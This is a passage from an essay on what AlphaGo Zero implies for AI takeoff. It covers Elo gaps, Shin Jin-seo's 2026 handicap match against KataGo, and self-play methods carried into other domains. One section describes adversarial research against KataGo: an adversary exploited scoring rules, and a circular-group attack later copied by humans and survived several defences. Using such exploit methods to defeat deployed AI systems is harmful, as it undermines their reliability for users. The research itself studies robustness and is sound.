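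The leader could also use the more efficient methods. If DeepMind had adopted Wu's improvements and kept its 5,000 TPUs, it would still have had about 180 times as many chips as Wu. The fall in the computing needed shows that a given level of ability can spread quickly once somebody has reached it. Whether rivals can catch a leader that keeps going depends on how much further the leader gets with its extra computing, and in Go, extra computing brought smaller gains as programs got stronger.

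## How far above human play the systems were, and how reliably

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's rise as a sign that human ability is nowhere near the limit of what is possible. Even for Go alone, that conclusion depends on how far the program surpassed the best players and whether it did so in every kind of position. The usual evidence is its Elo rating, roughly 1,500 points above the best human's.

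### What an Elo gap measures

In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent wins ten games for every loss, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A human playing a system rated 1,500 points higher would win about one game in 5,600.

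Nobody has played that many games against AlphaGo Zero. The figure comes from adding up smaller gaps, from human professionals to AlphaGo Lee, from AlphaGo Lee to Master, and so on up to AlphaGo Zero. The links to human players are the weakest. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, but with only five games the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 160 points in Lee's favour to 900 in the program's. Master's 60–0 record is much firmer evidence. It puts Master at least about 500 points above the professionals it played, but it sets no upper limit, because a much larger gap would also produce a perfect score.

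Elo also gives each player a single number, so it can't describe a cycle. If program A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent, and C beats A in 90 percent, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts even games between them. This is a risk with self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may learn to beat them in ways that don't help against anyone else. Silver and colleagues calculated AlphaZero's ratings from games at one second per move between successive versions of the program and one outside opponent. In Go, that opponent was AlphaGo Lee, another DeepMind program.

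Estimates of a system's strength relative to humans can vary widely with the reference point. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero that examined only 800 positions per move. They compared it with two much weaker programs, one of them at two settings, whose strength against humans was roughly known. The three estimates were 3,174, 3,419 and 3,813. The lowest would place the system level with about the 300th-best human, and the highest nearly level with the best.

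Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the strongest human at least 90 percent of the time, then added the rating gaps between ELF OpenGo and several versions of KataGo. This gave KataGo a rating of about 4,500 when it examined 512 positions per move, over 600 points above the top human. They acknowledge that a 20–0 record supports a win rate of only about 83 percent at the usual level of statistical confidence.

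### Shin Jin-seo and the two-stone handicap

Go players can also measure a gap in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. The number of stones that makes the games even shows how far apart the players are. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, two stones are worth roughly 18 points on a 361-point board.

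In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in a Seoul match marking ten years since Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July, and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July. Before the match, he said that winning an even game against AI was currently impossible.

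Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports Shin Jin-seo's first official win over KataGo. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move and ran on four gaming graphics cards. The newspaper adds that KataGo had dominated professionals in earlier games with a two-stone handicap, and had often won when they took three or four stones.

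The result surprised people who followed Go. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and that some analysts thought Shin might need six stones. Shin put his chances at about 10 percent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). If he meant 10 percent in each game, he had only about a 3 percent chance of winning at least two of the three. He was probably stronger than he thought, but three games are too few to show by how much. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

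Earlier handicap matches had gone much worse for humans. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie in 77 moves in January 2018. Fine Art won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals that month, so it was still about 350 Elo points stronger than them after the handicap. Aja Huang, who helped create AlphaGo, said that Master had beaten him in slow games even when he took four stones. Li Qincheng beat Fine Art in November 2018 in what people called a two-stone game. But a player in the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) pointed out that Black still seemed to be giving White the usual 7.5 points for moving first, which would make the real handicap smaller.

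Two stones were enough for Shin even though KataGo was far ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo gained about 150 Elo points each time it doubled the number of positions it examined. The version Shin played could reportedly examine 26,000 positions in 20 seconds, which would put it well over 1,000 points above any human.

Elo measures how often the stronger player wins, while handicap stones measure how many points that player can make up. If one player outscores another by 15 points on average and the margin typically varies by 5 points from game to game, the weaker player wins about one game in 740, a gap of about 1,150 Elo points. If the margin typically varies by 10 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 15, and the gap is only about 460. A very consistent program can therefore have an enormous Elo lead while outscoring its opponent by a fairly small amount. A human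 may have only a tiny chance of winning an even game against KataGo, but Shin's match suggests that a handicap worth about 5 percent of the board is enough to make the games competitive.

The handicap may also understate the gap. Shin said that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when behind. Its search assumes the opponent will answer roughly as KataGo would, so it does not favor traps that only a human would fall into. A program trained to beat humans from a losing position might do better. Shin, by contrast, had spent months studying KataGo, which had learned nothing about him.

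### How to beat KataGo by playing badly

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero had, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random settings and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones and let them search more.

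The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo. It exploited the scoring rules. KataGo surrounded most of the board and passed while a few of the adversary's stones remained inside its territory, and the adversary then passed too, ending the game. Human players would have called those stones dead, but Tromp–Taylor scoring counted them, which put the adversary ahead.

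The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture.

This adversary won 97 percent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, even though the adversary could beat KataGo and KataGo could beat any professional in an even game. Elo can't represent this kind of cycle.

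People could also copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on the online server KGS more than 90 percent of the time, without computer help. He won even after giving it nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine stones would almost never lose to any opponent, human or machine. Other people have since used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art, Leela Zero and Sai.

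David Wu, who wrote KataGo, told Go Magic that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake. His best explanation is that they rely on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are empty points inside it that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, and such loops are rare in self-play. People can usually understand the exception once somebody explains it, but a network seems to need a great many examples.

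KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before a program trained for the purpose found it.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with circular groups. Later versions beat the original adversary easily. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that fix and two others by training new adversaries against each.

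| Defence | How the new adversary won | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on circular positions, December 2023 version | made KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on circular positions, May 2024 version | a bigger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a new circular attack | 512 | 81% |
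| Nine rounds of attack and defence | the last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | a circular attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers repeatedly trained a new adversary against the latest KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat it. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had already met but kept losing to new ones. Training the new adversaries took far less compute than training KataGo, under 5 percent as much for the one that won 81 percent of its games. But that adversary won only 4 percent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, so the defence did help.

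For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the fault came from the small filters of convolutional layers. They trained a Go program built on a transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. With deep search it played at roughly the level of top professionals, but it still misjudged circular groups. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

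A human expert could copy several of these attacks as well. By contrast, people can easily teach a novice how to defend against them.

Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is unsolved because there are too many possible combinations to practise. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the flaws of programs trained like AlphaZero, and mentions that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn. Shin's wins in 2026 don't seem to have involved circular groups. He won the second game with a long corner sequence and a fight in the centre, and the third by quietly building territory.

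These results weaken the claim that the programs had mastered Go. They had become much better than people at the positions that arise between strong players, though they remained worse than amateurs at some rarer ones. This matters for takeoff because a system could be far ahead of everyone on average and still lose to a weaker opponent who had a copy to practise against. But the opponent that beat KataGo needed thousands of GPU-days and an unchanging copy of the program. An AI that kept its design secret, or learned from its losses, would be harder to exploit.

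### What people learned from the programs

The programs' unfamiliar moves gave professionals new ideas to study. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to compare 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the alternatives. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became better on average.

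But the program also did the scoring, so a player who memorised the openings it rated highest would score better without necessarily understanding more. Shin Jin-seo's match is a useful check because he had to win the games. In the second game, he followed a computer-style corner sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. In the third, he deliberately left the lines he had studied and won by a larger margin. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that without ten years of training with AI, winning would have been difficult even with three stones.

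Chosun Online reports that today's KataGo could give the AlphaGo of 2016 a three-stone handicap and play an even match. If that is right, and Shin is close to even with KataGo when he gets two stones, the best human is now stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. People took ten years to learn this much from machines, while AlphaGo Zero passed the same program in 36 hours.

People and programs also helped each other with a famous problem from an eighteenth-century Go book. Wu says that an ordinary Go program is hopeless at it, because the solution depends on a huge group that White or Black seems able to capture at once, though neither can. After a week of training on that one position, KataGo found moves that generations of analysts had missed. Volunteers working with KataGo then improved the analysis.

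In an experiment published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess players ideas from AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas about good play, and kept those that another network could learn and that were rare in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved. With only four players and no comparison group, practice may explain some of the gain, but the experiment suggests that humans can learn at least some of AlphaZero's chess ideas.

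### A game with a ceiling

Go has a finite board and involves no chance, so every position has a best possible result, and no player can do better than always achieving it. People may already be close to that limit on very small boards. Wu used months of computing to analyze the 7 × 7 board, which human analysts had studied since the 1990s. KataGo confirmed many of their lines, and its main discovery was a surprising move that gains Black one point. Wu guesses that the best programs play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board most of the time if they have enough computing power, but nobody can prove it.

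On the full board, nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. An old saying among Go players held that a top professional would need about three handicap stones to beat God. That now seems to overrate the top players of 2016. If AlphaGo would need three stones against KataGo, Lee Sedol would probably have needed at least as many, and a perfect player would be stronger than KataGo.

Shin's match gives a rough idea of how much today's best human loses on each move. An 18-point gap, spread over the 110 to 145 moves he played in each game, is between an eighth and a sixth of a point per move. His average move is only slightly worse than KataGo's, but the small losses add up, so he would almost certainly lose an even game.

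Other tasks may leave more or less room to outperform people than Go does. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could do better. For work such as designing a drug or running a company, nobody knows what perfect performance would look like or how far people are from it. The large gap in Go is some evidence that people can be well short of the best possible performance at something they have practised for centuries, but we can't infer from it how big the gap is in other tasks.

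Even if we knew the size of a skill gap, we would not know how much power it brings. Shin's two stones gave him a head start in resources that offset a huge difference in ability. A single AI project trying to outgrow the rest of the world would start with a far smaller share of resources than White has in a two-stone game. But the size of a Go board is fixed, whereas a project could use its skill to gain money or computing power and reinvest them, which might shrink its early disadvantage.

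## What happened when the method left board games

AlphaGo Zero learned under unusually good conditions. It had exact rules, full information, a clear score and an opponent of equal strength. Researchers have since tried related methods without one or more of these. Their results show how often a system still did not need the human knowledge Hanson thought it would.

### Rules the program has to work out

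DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaZero in 2019, plans ahead without knowing the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules that AlphaZero's search had relied on with a model that the program learns for itself:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

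The function $h$ turns the program's observations, such as recent board positions or video game screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. From each hidden state, $f$ predicts a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search runs much as before, but over hidden states.

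MuZero trains its model by running it for five steps along a game it has already played, then adjusting it so that its policy, value and reward match what the search and the game produced. The model only has to predict what matters for choosing a move, which is easier than predicting every stone or pixel, so its hidden state doesn't need to resemble a board.

MuZero learned without data from human play, using 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training in each board game. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Its search still worked well when DeepMind gave it ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them.

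In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, MuZero scored zero and the human tester scored 4,753. Searching longer helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari games.

MuZero also needed a great deal of practice. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, about ten and a half years of continuous play, which DeepMind's computers got through in 12 hours. It planned its moves without a simulator but still needed one to practise in, because the actual game supplied the result of every move it made. MuZero is good evidence that a system can learn a usable model from experience, but it does not show that a system can do so where experience is slow or expensive.

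By 2026, a very different kind of system, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could learn new rules from very little experience. ARC-AGI-3 gives its players no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its private reasoning between requests.

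The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

In another test, Astra could write and run code, and it built a model of each game and a search program that used the model to plan. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program that found routes, then added the rules of combat and the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra built for itself the kind of simulator and search that DeepMind had given AlphaZero.

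MuZero started from random settings and learned each game over billions of frames. Astra had already learned from human text and did not need to train on the puzzles. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is therefore evidence that a system can learn rules quickly once it has a broad background, but little evidence about learning from scratch. ARC Prize also notes that the puzzles involve no chance and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

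### Hidden cards

Libratus, the poker program that beat four professionals in January 2017, used self-play with a different kind of search. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so the program first solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as the same and allowed only some bet sizes (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

The program played this game against itself. For every action at every decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its usual mixture of actions. Suppose the program folds, calls and raises equally often, and these would have earned 0, 2 and 7 chips. The average is 3, so the regrets are −3, −1 and +4, and the program raises more often next time. If its opponent learns to exploit those raises, the regret for raising falls. Over many games, the program's average strategy approaches an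 equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

Libratus mostly followed this prepared strategy in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. The new strategy was designed so that the opponent would do no better against it than against the prepared one, whatever cards they held. At night, Libratus worked out replies to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most.

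Libratus roughly tied with Brown and Sandholm's previous program without these extra calculations and easily beat it with them. Against the professionals, it won an average of 0.147 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per hand over 120,000 hands.

Brown and Sandholm say that the techniques use no human data or expert knowledge of poker. That is nearly right, but they chose most of the bet sizes in the simplified game by looking at what earlier top programs did, and the overnight work depended on which bets the professionals made. Their later program Pluribus also needed no human games. It learned by self-play for eight days on a single server and beat professionals in six-player poker in 2019.

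### Games with thousands of decisions

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. A copy of the same network controlled each character. The program used no tree search, and it played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

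In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but the rate would still be 99.0 percent without them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, some more than once.

OpenAI Five learned without human games, but the researchers gave it a good deal of other help:

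- It received rewards for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. Members of the team chose these rewards from their knowledge of the game, and the extra rewards were important for successful training.
- Hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.
- OpenAI limited its games to 17 of the 117 heroes and left out some items.

Training took ten months and about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The researchers changed the network or the game about every two weeks, each time carrying over what the network had learned. OpenAI later trained a new copy from scratch with the final design. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and it beat the original in about 98 percent of games. Much of the original ten months therefore went to people working out what to train.

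DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a game in which a player builds an economy and an army while hundreds of units move in real time. Self-play alone worked poorly. A program that has learned to fight on the ground will usually lose when it first tries aircraft, because building and using them well takes a long, precise series of actions. Random attempts almost never produce that series, so the program never learns that aircraft could win.

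Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used 971,000 recorded human games to train the network in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The network first learned to imitate the players. Later training penalized it for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game.

In a smaller AlphaStar experiment on one StarCraft map, a program that learned without human data reached an Elo rating of about 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the easiest opponent built into the game. The method was far worse without human data, but the experiment was much shorter than AlphaStar's main training, so it does not show that learning StarCraft from nothing is impossible.

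StarCraft strategies can also beat one another in a cycle, so DeepMind trained a league of 12 programs, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. They did this during training, whereas the adversary found weaknesses in KataGo after it was finished. The league used 32 TPUs per program for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years. That is close to the total for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, though the league used newer chips.

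AlphaStar rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players, compared with 84 percent when it had only learned to imitate human players. Its play was excellent, but not as strong relative to the best humans as AlphaGo Zero's had been in Go. DeepMind also kept AlphaStar's identity secret during the test games, so its opponents had little chance to study its habits.

The two projects found good strategies in different ways. OpenAI rewarded its program for small steps towards winning, and DeepMind trained its program on games played by people. Both relied on human knowledge to guide the search for strategies, whereas AlphaGo Zero had not.

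### Partners who are people

Self-play has a special advantage in games where two sides have opposite goals, because a program that finds an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, even an unfamiliar one. This guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. Two programs that learn to drive by practising together may both settle on the left side of the road, which fails when they meet drivers who keep right.

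Researchers have tested self-play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must show their intentions through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a program called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. DipNet beat the hand-written programs of the time both before and after self-play.

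*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a program that learned without human games. It settled on a style that fit poorly with the play of programs that had started from human data. In a related experiment, another program did better against human-like players if researchers stopped its self-play training early, or if a fixed network trained on human games suggested the moves the program considered during training, because too much self-play had taken it further from the way people play.

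According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), self-play alone does not guarantee good results with human partners, even with unlimited computing. For example, if the players could talk, a program trained from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

The researchers' solution was to keep the program close to human behaviour while letting it improve. In its basic form, the method chooses an action $a$ with probability

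$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is how often a person would choose the action, according to a network trained on human games, and $Q(a)$ is how well the action is likely to turn out. A large $\lambda$ keeps the program close to human play, and a small one gives $Q$ more influence. If people play A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, and $Q$ is 0.1 higher for B, the program plays B about 23 percent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 94 percent with $\lambda = 0.02$.

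Two versions of Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy without negotiation, ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, including experts. Meta's Cicero then played the full game in 2022, negotiating with people in writing, and finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game. It had learned to write messages by training on those of human players.

A system that has to bargain with people or work alongside them therefore needs to learn from human behaviour. This is a reason to expect advanced AI to use human data. Such data is plentiful, so needing it is not much reason to expect AI to develop slowly.

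### Robots

A robot can practise in a simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can train at once. The simulation is never exact, so engineers often vary its friction, weights and delays. A program that works across all these variations may also work in the real world.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) shows that this approach can work on a physical task but takes a lot of training. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, a robot hand could turn the faces of a real cube while holding it. It finished 20 percent of attempts on the hardest scrambles and 60 percent on easier ones. An ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the network learned only how to move the fingers.

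Drone racing went much better. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a program trained in simulation for less than an hour on one workstation. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors. They also knew the course in advance, and the physics of a racing drone is easier to simulate than the physics of a hand holding an object.

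Robots that do many different jobs have depended more on people, and the broadest systems going into 2026 began with human demonstrations, then improved through their own practice. The company Physical Intelligence built its 2024 system π0 from a network that had already learned from images and text, then trained it on recordings of people operating robots in 68 tasks. A version the company announced in November 2025 also learned from its own attempts on real robots, with people stepping in to correct it.

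Practice on physical machines is slow, as the closed-world objection predicts. Drone racing shows that engineers can nearly eliminate this delay when they have a good enough simulator for the task. Building the simulator then becomes the slow part, and that work differs for each kind of task.

### Proofs in place of games

Mathematics has exact rules but no opponent. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. DeepMind used this checking to adapt AlphaZero's method in AlphaProof, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

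In AlphaProof, a position is a list of what remains to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean code. Lean works out the new position after each line, so the program has a perfect simulator. A language model suggests possible lines, and a value output estimates how many more steps the proof will need. If a step splits the problem into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, so the search scores the step by its hardest part.

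The researchers also needed a large supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. They had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Bad translations were often still useful for practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. When AlphaProof got stuck on a contest problem, it produced many variations and trained on those. The easier ones helped it work towards solving the original, much as opponents of equal strength had helped AlphaGo Zero improve.

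At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with DeepMind's geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

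Before AlphaProof practiced on its own, its language model learned from human text and code, and then from proofs that people had written in Lean. Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2025 that AlphaProof saw about 100,000 human proofs and then produced about 100 million of its own.

### "Zero" methods that start from human text

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero. "Zero" refers only to the last stage of its training, in which the model learned to reason without examples of human reasoning. The model started from DeepSeek-V3, a large network already trained on trillions of tokens of text.

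In that last stage, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them. Training compared each answer with the average for its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for an answer, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, a right answer gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

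This shows why the earlier training on text matters. A model that gets a question right 15.6 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts. With a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt, it would produce a right answer for only about one question in 62,000. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because a game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random.

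DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. The training that produced this gain used about 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.8 million to train DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from. The result shows that a model already trained on human text can find ways of reasoning that nobody demonstrated to it, with relatively little additional compute.

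Later methods also stopped using questions written by people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent small programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model earned rewards for inventing puzzles it could solve sometimes but not always. This gave it something like the equally strong opponent that self-play provides in board games, but the model had already learned about programming from what people had written.

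### Mathematics in 2026

The largest recent gains have come in mathematics, where computers can check many answers at once. GPT-6 Astra raised the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier to nearly 100 percent. According to QbitAI, it later solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI says that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It describes the model as the result of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The pretraining makes Astra closer to AlphaGo, which started from human games, than to AlphaGo Zero.

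In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. Many come with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

When Lean has checked a proof, the steps are very unlikely to be wrong, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result matters. They had only just begun this work by 7 October. The other manuscripts remain unconfirmed.

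Even without those manuscripts, the FrontierMath scores show that progress in a broad and difficult subject can be about as fast as it was in Go. They also support the narrower version of the closed-world objection, because AI gained quickly in a field where it can practise without waiting for events in the outside world. But they are weak evidence that AI can learn without human knowledge, since Astra started with a large share of what people have written.

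| Condition relaxed | System | Human data needed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules not given | MuZero | No | Matched AlphaZero and set a new record on Atari |
| Rules not given, little practice | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, human text | 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up |
| Hidden information | Libratus | No human games | Beat four poker professionals |
| Hidden information and long games | OpenAI Five | No human games, but hand-made rewards and rules | Beat the world champions at a limited version of Dota 2 |
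| Hidden information and long games | AlphaStar | Yes, 971,000 games | Above 99.8 percent of ranked StarCraft II players |
| Cooperation with people | Diplodocus | Yes, human games | First and third in a tournament with people |
| Exact simulator | Swift | No human flights, but data from real flights | Won 15 of 25 drone races against champions |
| Exact simulator, many tasks | π0 | Yes, human text, images and demonstrations | Learned many household and workshop tasks |
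| No opponent, exact check | AlphaProof | Yes, human text and proofs | Silver-medal standard, together with a geometry program |
| No opponent, exact check | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes, human text | 15.6 to over 70 percent on a mathematics contest |

### Silver's bet on experience

Silver has concluded from AlphaZero that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, a view he and Sutton argued for in their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they propose agents that would keep learning for months or years, as people and animals do, and would use world models, internal simulations that predict the results of their actions.

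Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate people has trouble discovering what nobody knows. If people also judge its answers, it will not learn to prefer a good idea that the judges fail to recognise. The two would rather score a system by the effects its actions have in the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. Silver and Sutton expect the data that agents gather this way to far exceed the supply of human data.

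"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof as its best example of the shift from human data to experience, but AlphaProof began with human text and proofs. Its proofs could also be checked almost instantly, whereas a health assistant may wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and even then can't be sure the advice was the reason. The essay makes a good case that experience could add to human data, but a weaker one for doing without human data altogether.

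Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build a system that can discover knowledge without relying on large collections of human data. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source.

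*Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (Exame, 2026) reported in April that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established commercial product. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that it had hired six senior people, including DeepMind veterans. These reports describe the company's resources but contain no results from a trained system.

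As of early October 2026, nobody had announced a system that had learned from scratch and was as broad as today's language models. DeepMind came closest in simulated worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained from scratch on millions of computer-generated tasks in a three-dimensional playground. The agents could handle some games they had never seen, such as hide-and-seek, but their abilities did not extend beyond that playground. DeepMind's Dreamer later learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and found diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. However, it needed a separate training run for each task, as AlphaZero did for each game.

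This doesn't show that a broad system can't learn from nothing. Human text is plentiful and gives a network a working start in almost every subject, so until recently few laboratories had a reason to try without it.

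## Whether AI research resembles Go

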